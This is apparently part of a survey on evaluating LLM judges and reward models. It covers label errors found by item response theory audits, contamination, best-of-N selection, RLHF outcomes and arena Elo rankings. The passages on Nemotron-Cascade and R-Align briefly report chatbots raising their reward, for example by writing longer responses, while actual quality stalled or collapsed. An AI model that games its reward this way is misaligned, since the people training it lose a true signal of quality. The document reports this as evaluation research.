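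The source of the labels can change a score even when the material is similar. Lambert and colleagues also tested models on MT-Bench comparisons, once with GPT-4's verdicts as the answer key and once with people's. Llama 3 8B matched GPT-4 on 77.6% of the comparisons and people on 68.0%. GPT-4o's scores were 84.7% and 72.0%. People disagree with one another more than a single model disagrees with itself, which lowers the scores against people's verdicts. But Claude 3 Haiku scored lower against GPT-4's verdicts (50.1%) than against people's (63.8%), so using GPT-4's verdicts as the answer key can also raise the scores of models that judge as GPT-4 does.

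For a more direct comparison with human preferences, Malik and colleagues tested 17 of their reward models on RewardBench 2 and on a benchmark made from people's votes between chatbot responses. They had deliberately trained some of the models on reversed preferences. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.89, but this falls to about 0.46 without three very weak models. The other 14 scored from 49.8 to 72.6 on RewardBench 2 but only from 59.5 to 63.5 on the human votes. So RewardBench 2 can identify a broken reward model, but among working ones a much higher score may mean only slightly more agreement with people.

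## Audits of the benchmarks: wrong labels, contamination and use in practice

A benchmark marks a judge wrong whenever the judge disagrees with the official answer, so errors in the official answers make the scores inaccurate. Developers rarely recheck these answers after release, and new benchmarks often copy items from old ones. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched for label errors in seven benchmarks with 20,986 items. Four of the benchmarks test judges and reward models: RewardBench, RewardBench 2 (which Land helped to build), RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The other three are multiple-choice tests in science and mathematics.

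### Item response theory

Land and Bikel used the answers of 114 models to find suspicious items among the 20,986, because rereading them all would take too long. The models, six of them dedicated reward models, date from 2023 to 2026 and range from 0.8 billion parameters to the largest commercial systems.

The method, item response theory, comes from the design of exams for people. An ordinary exam score just counts correct answers. Item response theory estimates how able each test-taker is and, at the same time, how each question behaves. The version in the audit has four parameters per item:

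$$P(y_{im} = 1) = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big)$$

Here $y_{im} = 1$ means that model $m$ gave the official answer to item $i$, and $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across models. The difficulty $b_i$ is the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends, and $a_i$ sets its steepness. The weakest models give the official answer with probability $c_i$ and the strongest with probability $d_i$.

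The last parameter reveals wrong labels. Take a pairwise item with $a = 2$, $b = 0$ and $c = 0.5$, on which the weakest models guess:

| Ability of the model | Chance of giving the official answer, label correct ($d = 1$) | Chance of giving the official answer, label wrong ($d = 0$) |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

Strong models are more likely than weak ones to solve a hard item, even if few models solve it. If the item's label is wrong, stronger models are less likely to match it.

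Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities from 16,300 items on which better models generally did better, so that bad labels would distort the scale as little as possible. They then fitted each item's curve twice, once with $d_i$ fixed at 1 and once at 0, and compared the fits:

$$\Delta \ell_i = \ell_i(d_i = 0) - \ell_i(d_i = 1)$$

$\ell_i$ is the average log-probability that the fitted curve gives to the models' actual answers. If $\Delta \ell_i$ is positive, the wrong-label curve fits better, and the audit flags the item.

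### How reliable the flags are

The audit flagged 874 of the 19,164 items it could fit. Among the 200 with the strongest signal, 95% had a wrong label, not counting items where either answer was defensible. Of all 874, 81% had wrong or debatable labels, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. That 3% is about 550 items, so the audit probably missed a large share of the wrong or debatable labels.

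These percentages depend on GPT-5.4's judgments, because Land and Bikel couldn't check every item by hand. They gave GPT-5.4 the arguments of up to three models on each side and had it judge whether the official answer was right. The 95% precision is therefore mainly the share of flagged items whose official answer GPT-5.4 judged wrong. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Leaving it out hardly changed the ranking of suspicious items, but this doesn't rule out mistakes that strong models share.

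There are two better reasons to trust the flags. The first is that Land and Bikel read every item with a signal above 0.05, except the science questions, and confirmed many of the errors. They also found that GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted an official answer that they would have called debatable. The second is that the audit flagged only 6 of 165 items on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts had validated. Land and Bikel treat those six as false alarms, on which weak models guess and strong ones choose the same plausible wrong answer. Such items produce the same pattern as a wrong label, so a flagged item should be reread before its label is changed.

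Most of the signal comes from disagreement among strong models. Counting only how often the ten best models reject the official answer gives 91.5% precision among the top 200 flags. The full method also works with half as many models. Of its top 100 flags, 98% were correct with all 114 models and 97% with 57, but only 71% with seven.

### Where the wrong labels come from

The most common cause of wrong labels is a mechanical rule for deciding which response is better. RM-Bench pairs short correct responses with elaborate incorrect ones. When a user asks how to make escargot, the response labeled better is a one-sentence summary, while the one labeled worse gives ingredients, measurements and an oven temperature. RewardBench has a similar problem with pairs that GPT-4 rated. In one pair about business etiquette in Japan, the response labeled better states that women are expected to take the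 lead in meetings, the opposite of the usual custom. The rejected response is shorter and accurate.

Other errors come from an older dataset. One question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The correct answer is 240, but the official answer is 150, and the multiple-choice version doesn't include 240 as an option. JudgeBench inherited a question about the length of the path of a hawk's falling prey. The correct answer is 209.1 metres, but an intermediate dataset had changed the key to 198.7, so judges must choose between 198.7 and 202.7, both of which are wrong.

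Some items have no single best answer. In one RewardBench pair, the task is to write a slogan for an environmental group, and "Saving Our Planet, One Step at a Time" is labelled better than "Preserving Nature's Symphony: Harmonizing for Wildlife Conservation". Such a pair does little harm in training data, because the noise averages out over many examples, but in a benchmark it marks a judge wrong for choosing the other slogan as a matter of taste.

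The table adds up the counts in the audit's appendix. The middle column leaves out items that the audit could not fit, mostly because all the generative models gave the same answer.

| Benchmark | Items fitted | Flagged | Share | Signal above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 2,126 | 86 | 4.0% | 54 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1,373 | 139 | 10.1% | 63 |
| RM-Bench | 9,102 | 596 | 6.5% | 374 |
| JudgeBench | 241 | 21 | 8.7% | 12 |
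| Three factual tests | 6,322 | 32 | 0.5% | 19 (without GPQA) |

The newer RewardBench has a higher share of suspicious labels than the original. Its worst section is precise instruction following, where the audit flagged 23 of 112 items. In that section, a response can pass the automatic check for the constraint but still answer the question badly. In the original RewardBench, the audit flagged 13% of the Chat pairs but less than 1% of the Reasoning pairs.

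These numbers are large compared with the differences between small judges. The 86 flagged pairs are about 3% of the RewardBench pairs in the audit, and Selene Mini scored at most 0.4 points higher than the two closest models.

The audit also changes how some RM-Bench results should be interpreted. It flagged 112 of the 349 hard chat comparisons (32%), so a reward model that fails them may be right not to prefer a useless one-line reply. It flagged only 3% of the hard mathematics comparisons, so the low scores there are still good evidence that presentation misleads small reward models.

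### A small reward model that agrees with the mistakes

A model that judges responses on their merits should disagree with wrong labels, so frequent agreement with them suggests that a model has learned the benchmark's answers or patterns in its labels.

Skywork-Reward-V2, the 8-billion-parameter scalar model that led RewardBench 2, matched 78% of the wrong labels detected in the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. On the factual tests, it behaved like the other models.

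Land and Bikel leave two explanations open. One is accidental contamination. Skywork trained the model on 40 million comparisons from public preference datasets, which may overlap with the benchmarks' sources. The other is over-optimisation, in which developers choose models or generate training data to suit public benchmarks, so that a model gradually fits those benchmarks without being trained on the test items. A model might also follow the same rule of thumb as a benchmark's labels for a reason unrelated to either. Skywork hasn't released the training data for this version, so nobody outside the company can check.

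If the 40-point gap applied to all 139 flagged items in RewardBench 2, it would add about 4 points to the model's accuracy, or about 2 if it applied only to the 63 strongest. The model led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4.6 points. Without the extra points, it would still be a strong reward model, but it might not be the best.

### Saturation and fitting to the first RewardBench

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, found that parts of RewardBench were already too easy for GPT-4o. With a prompt that only asked for the better text, it scored above 97% on every programming subset. Each of these subsets has 164 pairs, so a better judge could get at most five more pairs right in each. GPT-4o scored above 90% on mathematics.

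The researchers therefore built harder tests. One pairs a correct solution with a failed attempt by GPT-4 for each of 310 competition programming problems. GPT-4o with a detailed prompt chose the correct program 38% of the time, worse than guessing. Self-preference may explain part of this, because GPT-4 wrote all the wrong programs. When the system could run the code before deciding, it chose correctly 72% of the time. A near-perfect score on RewardBench's code pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge difficult programs.

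The newest large models score near the maximum on RewardBench. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 95.6% of pairs right, and the seven best of 21 judges were within 0.03 of one another on kappa. If all 86 flagged labels are wrong, a judge that always chose the better response would score only about 97% on the audited pairs. Small judges still have room to improve. Qwen 3 8B scored 82.9%, and its kappa of 0.616 was the lowest of the 21.

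A score can also rise because developers tune their models to a particular test. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench matched less closely for outside models than for their own reward models. They suggest that the outside models may have been fitted to the first version. This is only weak evidence, since the outside models also vary more in design and training data, which could by itself make the scores match less closely. But the original RewardBench had been public for over a year, and developers often used its scores to advertise their reward models.

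### Choosing the best of several responses

Even a benchmark with flawed labels could be useful if it predicted how well a reward model does its job. One such job is best-of-N sampling, in which a chatbot generates $N$ responses and the reward model keeps the one it scores highest:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y_1, \dots, y_N} r(x, y_i)$$

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on responses from Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter chatbot. The chatbot wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of mathematics, programming, general knowledge and instruction following. For each prompt, the researchers counted only the response that the reward model rated highest. The reward models' average results on these tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores.

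RewardBench 2 is therefore a good first filter for this use. Factuality scores were the best predictor, perhaps because spotting a false statement helps with almost any question. Focus and Ties scores were weaker predictors, since none of the seven tests measures those skills directly. The 113 models range from poor to excellent, which raises the correlation, so it is less useful for choosing between two good models. It also provides little evidence about generative judges, whose whole-number ratings would often tie.

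A larger $N$ doesn't always help. A larger set of responses is more likely to include a correct one, but also more likely to include a wrong one that the reward model scores too highly. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* that many reward models chose worse programs as $N$ rose towards 32.

### Training a chatbot with a reward model

Reinforcement learning puts a reward model under much more pressure, because the chatbot keeps changing in whatever direction raises its score. Training usually aims for

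$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the chatbot in training and $\pi_0$ is the chatbot at the start. The second term penalises moving too far from the starting point, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Malik and colleagues trained the Tulu chatbot with 17 reward models. Before this training, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A suitable reward model raised the average to about 60, whether that model scored 49.8 or 68.5 on RewardBench 2. Only very weak reward models did worse.

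It mattered more whether the reward model and the chatbot came from the same starting model. When they didn't, results dropped sharply, and several of the top scorers on RewardBench 2 barely improved the chatbot at all. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did badly at training Tulu 3 8B, even though both descend from the same Meta base model. Results also suffered when the reward model and the chatbot were trained on different prompts. The researchers advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to a model from their own chatbot's lineage, instead of downloading the reward model itself.

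Accuracy is also limited as a predictor of training results because it counts every wrong ranking as equally bad, a weakness that *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) examines. Some errors do no harm in training, and a few even help. Misranking two responses that the chatbot almost never writes, for example, has little effect on its training. The paper's alternative measures weight errors by the harm they do. These measures usually predicted training results better than accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

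### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick and colleagues built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, to predict what people would think of a chatbot trained with a given reward model. It contains 16,038 votes by people choosing between chatbot responses. It also contains a separate set of responses that programs can mark as right or wrong.

To find out which scores matter, the researchers trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different reward model. Each reward model ranked 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The top-ranked response served as the good example for direct preference optimization, and a response chosen at random from the ranking served as the bad one. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, then cast 12,190 votes on the resulting models.

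| Reward model used in training | Parameters | Arena score of the chatbot | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene | 70 billion | 1216 | 1206–1226 |
| Athene | 8 billion | 1209 | 1199–1219 |
| InternLM2 | 7 billion | 1204 | 1194–1212 |
| OffsetBias | 8 billion | 1200 | 1191–1209 |
| ArmoRM | 8 billion | 1189 | 1181–1198 |
| None (original chatbot) | – | 1178 | 1168–1187 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 1176 | 1166–1185 |
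| Skywork, Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| InternLM2 | 20 billion | 1173 | 1163–1182 |
| Nemotron | 340 billion | 1172 | 1163–1180 |

Small reward models did well. Athene's 8-billion-parameter model performed almost as well as the 70-billion one, and a chatbot trained with it would win about 54% of votes against the original chatbot. Training with the largest reward model did not improve the chatbot. Neither did training with Skywork's 8-billion model, although that model had the highest average score in the RM-Bench study.

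Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor of these results, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest category predicted them slightly better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because a chatbot learns to exploit any weak spot during training. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results.

Nine reward models are too few for a firm conclusion. The standard 95% interval for the correlation of 0.77 is about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers picked this measure as the best of many. They also chose reward models that did well on RewardBench, and among models with similar scores even a negative correlation can arise by chance. Frick helped to develop Athene, which took the top two places. The safest conclusion is that RewardBench couldn't distinguish between good reward models in 2024.

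The good results for small models may not carry over to longer training. In this experiment, each reward model ranked a fixed set of responses only once, so the chatbot couldn't learn to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) used reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters in reinforcement learning, and the largest gave the best results on a chat benchmark. The chatbot trained with the 7-billion-parameter model raised its reward by writing longer responses. In that paper, a higher RewardBench score didn't always lead to a better chatbot either.

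More recent benchmarks are designed to close this gap between benchmark accuracy and performance in practice. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models score responses according to individual users' preferences, reports that its scores predict the results of best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning much better than those of other benchmarks do.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

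Generative judges write out their reasons, which offers another way to explain why judges with equal scores can lead to different training results. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had nearly identical accuracy on three benchmarks. The study used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter chatbot. The chatbot kept improving with Qwen3-14B, but with RRM-32B its actual performance collapsed while its rewards rose steadily.

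The researchers then checked how often judges reached a correct verdict for a bad reason. Suppose a user is upset about a presentation that went terribly, and one response is kind while the other is clinical. A judge that prefers the kind response because it has bullet points has picked the right one, but a chatbot trained on that judge's verdicts will learn to write bullet points.

The table shows results on a pairwise version of RewardBench 2, which gives higher scores than the standard one.

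| Judge | Correct verdicts | Share of these with a bad reason | Verdict and reason both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 92.6% | 3.4% | 89.4% |
| RRM-32B | 88.5% | 36.7% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.9% | 20.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.3% | 27.4% | 61.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.7% | 24.6% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 89.2% | 25.9% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 89.8% | 21.7% | 70.3% |

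Qwen3-4B is 7 points behind GPT-5 in accuracy but more than 27 points behind when its reasons are scored too. Reinforcement learning for judges usually rewards only the verdict. Training this way raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 6.5 points without improving its reasons. In the 14-billion-parameter model, it increased the share of bad reasons from 20.1% to 29.0% and left accuracy almost unchanged.

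Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference reasons and checked whether each judge's reasons matched them, so a judge that reasons differently from Gemini may lose points unfairly. The contrast in training involves only two judges. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the chatbot, Qwen3-8B, and Malik and colleagues' experiments suggest that this alone could have helped.

### Predicting agreement with people in a new field

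Someone choosing a small judge for medical notes or legal letters wants to know whether a better benchmark score means better agreement with their own experts. The results of Norman and colleagues allow a partial test, because they measured the same 21 judges on three benchmarks. When the judges are ranked by kappa, the rank correlation is 0.89 between RewardBench and JudgeBench, but only 0.51 between either of these and MT-Bench, whose labels are human votes. A judge's rank on one test of correctness therefore predicts its rank on another well, but predicts its agreement with human preferences much less well.

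Llama 3.3 70B changed rank the most, from fifth on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. Some of the reordering is noise, because the judges' kappas on MT-Bench all lie between 0.376 and 0.511, so a tiny difference can move a judge several places. Qwen 3 8B, the smallest judge of known size, barely changed rank, coming 18th on MT-Bench, 19th on JudgeBench and last on RewardBench.

*InsightPro* (2026) tests model judges in a new field, evaluating research ideas. Three experts scored 72 ideas on six qualities, including novelty and soundness, without knowing which system had produced them. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57. The model judges' agreement with the experts rose with general ability, from 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra. General ability therefore seems a fair guide to which model judges best in an unfamiliar field. However, even the weakest judge in the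 comparison is far larger than a small judge, and the study doesn't compare its results with benchmark ranks.

No ranking can predict agreement with people in general when panels differ as much as Narayanan's experts and crowdworkers did. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* recommends that developers claim a judge can replace human raters only for the tasks and criteria on which they have shown it to be reliable, and that people keep reviewing the disputed items. None of these studies ranked several small judges on a public benchmark and then checked whether the order held when the judges were compared with specialists in a new field.

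## Community arenas where people vote on judges

In an arena, visitors to a website submit their own items and vote for the output they prefer, whereas benchmarks test a judge on fixed items with fixed answers. Atla's claim that Selene Mini ranked first in a public arena refers to Judge Arena, a site that Atla built and ran. The first files of Atla's *judge-arena* (2024), the program behind the site, date from 6 November 2024.

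### How Judge Arena worked

A visitor entered a user's message and an AI system's response to it, or loaded a ready-made example. The visitor could also edit the criteria, describe what each score from 1 to 5 meant and add a reference response. Two anonymous judge models then each gave a score and a critique, which appeared side by side. After the visitor voted for one of them or declared a tie, the site showed the models' names and rankings.

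The default example in an early version of *Judge Arena* was a multiple-choice question about which animal is least likely to live in a rainforest, with the response "C) Polar Bear". The answer is correct, but the default criteria reserved a 5 for "precise, comprehensive content", so one judge might give it a 5 for being right and another a 3 for lacking an explanation. The site had no official score and asked visitors to choose the judge that best matched their own judgment.

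The arena opened with 18 judges, according to Atla's discussion thread *Which models do you want to see on here?*. Five were small, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Prometheus 2 7B and Flow Judge joined later.

Atla took the idea for Judge Arena from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbots' answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how Chatbot Arena also lets people vote that both answers are bad. Judge Arena had no such option, so people could vote for a judge they thought was bad because the other was worse.

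### How votes become Elo scores

Judge Arena used Elo scores, a rating system from chess. If judges A and B have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected result for A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A judge with a lead of 100 points has an expected win rate of about 64%. After each vote, the program compared the actual result $S_A$ with the expected one and adjusted the score:

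$$R_A' = R_A + 32\,(S_A - E_A)$$

According to the policy page of Atla's *Judge Arena*, every judge started with a rating of 1,200. When two new judges met, the winner rose to 1,216 and the loser fell to 1,184. A judge rated 100 points above its opponent gained about 12 points for a win and lost about 20 for a loss.

A score based on few votes is very uncertain. For a judge that faces equally strong opponents $n$ times, without ties, the 95% margin of error is roughly

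$$\pm\, 1.96 \times \frac{400}{\ln 10} \times \frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \approx \pm\, \frac{681}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The table compares this estimate with margins from the November 2025 ranking on LMArena's *Text Arena*, which is Chatbot Arena under a later name.

| Votes on one model | Estimated margin (points) | Margin on LMArena (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±96 | – |
| 200 | ±48 | – |
| 562 | ±29 | ±26 |
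| 1,218 | ±20 | ±18 |
| 3,158 | ±12 | ±12 |

These margins assume that every vote counts equally. Under Judge Arena's rule, however, recent votes counted most, and a vote lost half its influence after about 15 more votes on the same judge. A score under this rule never settles down. Even after thousands of votes between evenly matched judges, it fluctuates with a standard deviation of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{200 \times 32}{\ln 10}} \approx 53 \text{ points}$$

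so its margin of error stays near ±100 points. Chatbot Arena also began with Elo scores but replaced them with a Bradley–Terry model, which uses the same formula for the expected result but fits all the votes at once.

### Selene Mini's first place

On 22 January 2025, a preview of Selene Mini ranked first, ahead of 25 other judges, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 50 times the size of Selene Mini. *Atla Selene Mini* calls the result preliminary. It plots 95% intervals around the scores but gives no vote counts.

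The site treated scores from fewer than 500 votes as preliminary, though it showed them by default. Each vote covers two judges, so bringing all 26 to 500 would have taken at least 6,500 votes. Even then, if all the judges had been equally good, luck would on average have put the top one about 31 points above the rest. That lead could have been much larger if Atla calculated the scores with the rule in its policy.

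*DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a newer arena, shows roughly how precise a small site's ratings can be. It collected 2,038 votes on 12 models that analyse data. The best model led the second by 133 points, with a 95% interval from 73 to 196. That lead is convincing despite the wide interval, but a 40-point lead with the same precision would not be, because its interval would include zero.

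The preview also wasn't the released model, which Atla connected to the arena in early 2025. It is unclear how much the two versions differed. A more serious case arose on Chatbot Arena that April, when Meta entered a special version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the arena's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to voters. Atla disclosed that its entry was an early version, but the abstract of its paper credits Selene Mini with first place.

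Voting had closed by July 2026, and Atla calls the scores left on the site the final community rankings. The first place in Atla's report is therefore a result from one day, about eleven weeks after the first code appeared.

### Atla's conflict of interest

Atla ran the arena, chose the judges, wrote the default criteria and trained the winning judge. It disclosed on the arena's policy page that it was training its own judge and would soon add it. Atla said it had looked for a regularly updated ranking of judges and found none, and that it was paying for the arena itself. It also thanked Clémentine Fourrier and Hugging Face, which hosted the site, for their "guidance and partnership" in setting it up, but that help doesn't amount to independent supervision of the votes.

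As safeguards, the arena hid the judges' names until after the vote and made its code public, and Atla promised to release 20% of the data periodically. Hiding the names is less effective if voters can recognise a judge by its style, as Atla's own staff might have been able to do, but there is no evidence that anyone manipulated the ranking.

The public code at first drew two judges at random with equal chances. Around New Year 2025, Atla changed it and added the note "New models appear more often". The change could look suspicious because it probably gave the preview more votes than it would otherwise have had. More votes make a score more precise, but they don't raise it by themselves, because the formula already accounts for the opponent's strength.

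### The audit of Chatbot Arena

Researchers have examined Chatbot Arena much more closely. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data covering two million votes and 243 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena, so they had an interest in the outcome.

Singh and colleagues' most serious criticism is that developers could privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. To measure the advantage, they entered two identical copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

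Arena, as the site is now called, replied that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap. They do, since the 17-point difference is only about 1.1 standard errors. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who can keep the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The table estimates how many points a developer would gain on average by choosing the highest-scoring of several identical copies.

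| Votes per copy | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14 | 38 | 55 |
| 500 | 9 | 24 | 35 |
| 3,000 | 4 | 10 | 14 |

Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced much larger gains, although their paper gives about 100 points for 10 versions but only about 50 for 20. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the simulated versions differ in quality, which the researchers chose. When versions do differ in quality, part of the gain is legitimate because the developer has found a better model. The part due to luck disappears as new votes come in after release.

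This problem matters more in a small arena, where each score is based on fewer votes and a single snapshot leaves no time for chance differences to average out. Atla mentions only one preview, so there is no sign that it picked the best of several. But a developer that also runs the arena could easily do so, and should report how many versions it tried.

Singh and colleagues also found that the arena showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days, models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest share for the small developer Reka was 3.3%. The operators deliberately show new and leading models more often. Under an earlier version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, a new model had five times the normal sampling weight until it had 3,000 votes, and a top-ten model had three times. Arena now reweights the votes to keep unequal sampling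 from biasing the scores.

Developers whose models appear more often also see more of the visitors' questions, an advantage that reweighting doesn't remove. Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on three mixtures of data. Its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the arena, was 23.5% without arena data and 49.9% when arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. Arena replied that a language model, not people, had judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would gain in the real arena. Atla had the best access in Judge Arena because it collected every vote, but it reports training Selene Mini on public datasets, which suggests that it didn't use this advantage.

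Chatbot Arena had listed 47 models as retired, but Singh and colleagues counted 205 that it had almost stopped showing without announcing it. They then simulated an arena with four models and two kinds of task, changing the mix of tasks halfway through. Removing one model at that point produced a completely different ranking.

Atla removed Flow Judge from Judge Arena because the web address that served the model returned an error, not because of a low score. The removal probably happened a few weeks after the January ranking. Any score that a removed judge keeps is based on an earlier period's visitors and default criteria, so it isn't fully comparable with the scores of judges that stayed.

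Chatbot Arena has since adopted some of the proposed reforms. Its April 2026 rules require a public list of retired models and at least 1,000 votes before a model joins the ranking. If a developer tested a model before release, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Developers may still test several versions and receive the results privately, although Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score.

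### What the votes measure

Even with thousands of votes and an independent operator, an arena would still measure which evaluations visitors prefer. This has some value because visitors can test judges on their own material with their own criteria, which RewardBench doesn't allow, and can see the critique as well as the verdict. But visitors usually have no verified answer to check the evaluations against, whereas tests with expert labels provide one.

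A persuasive judge can therefore beat a more accurate one. Suppose judge A gives the right yes/no verdict on 80% of items and judge B on 70%, and their errors are independent. They give the same verdict 62% of the time. Visitors recognise the right verdict whenever the judges disagree, but when they agree, visitors prefer B's better-written critique 70% of the time. Judge A's share of the votes is then

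$$0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.62 \times 0.3 \approx 0.43$$

The first term covers the items that only judge A gets right. Judge B wins the other 57% and would be about 50 Elo points ahead, even though it makes more mistakes. In practice, visitors wouldn't always recognise the right verdict, which could help or hurt the better judge.

Some evidence suggests that presentation affects votes on other kinds of output. When LMArena adjusted its chatbot ranking for length and formatting, the order of the models changed. In the *DSArena* study, three large judges agreed in 37 cases that one report was more correct while the other had better figures. People chose the more correct report 40.5% of the time. With so few cases, that isn't clearly different from an even split, so they showed no clear preference for correctness when it conflicted with presentation. The judges chose the more correct report 68–78%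 of the time, but this result is partly circular because they had also decided which report was more correct.

Visitors to Judge Arena also chose for themselves whether to vote. The site stored an anonymous identifier for each visitor but no information about expertise, so nobody can separate the votes of physicians or lawyers from the rest. To evaluate chatbots, the company Prolific instead recruited more than 20,000 people from 22 demographic groups. That makes a panel more representative, but it wouldn't ensure expertise on medical notes.

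Latent Space reports that Fourrier, who helped set up Judge Arena, also objects that arenas in general are impossible to reproduce, because outsiders don't know who voted for what. With a benchmark, another team can run the same test again to check the score.

### Later arenas and tests against votes

At least one other public arena, Qualifire's *AI Evaluators Arena*, ranks judges. Visitors compare two anonymous judges on one of four tasks, such as checking whether a text supports a claim or detecting unsafe content. The site lists Llama 4 Scout, a large model from Meta, with an Elo score of 1,725. It reports 40 wins and 28 losses for the model but only 44 evaluations, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. With either 44 or 68 votes, the score's margin of error would be at least 80 points. The site also has a section for accuracy on labelled datasets, which could show whether the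 judges that visitors prefer are also right. *JudgeArena* (2026) has almost the same name as Atla's site but is an unrelated software framework for testing with model judges.

Votes can also test judges indirectly. People vote on the original responses, and the judge's choices are compared with theirs, as Zheng and colleagues did with GPT-4. The voters don't see the judge's prose, so it can't influence them. Sun and colleagues ran this kind of test on 500 pairs of data analyses. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro each agreed with the voters on 66–67% of pairs, which is too close to rank the three judges. Each judge's votes were also used to rank the 12 models, and these rankings had rank correlations between 0.46 and 0.64 with the human ranking.

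This approach still treats people's preferences as the standard, so a judge loses credit when it corrects a voter's mistake. Arena has begun to separate accuracy from preference. In July 2026 it added a ranking that also takes factual accuracy into account, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. Later that month it introduced rankings by reward models based on millions of its users' votes, which will reflect those users' preferences.
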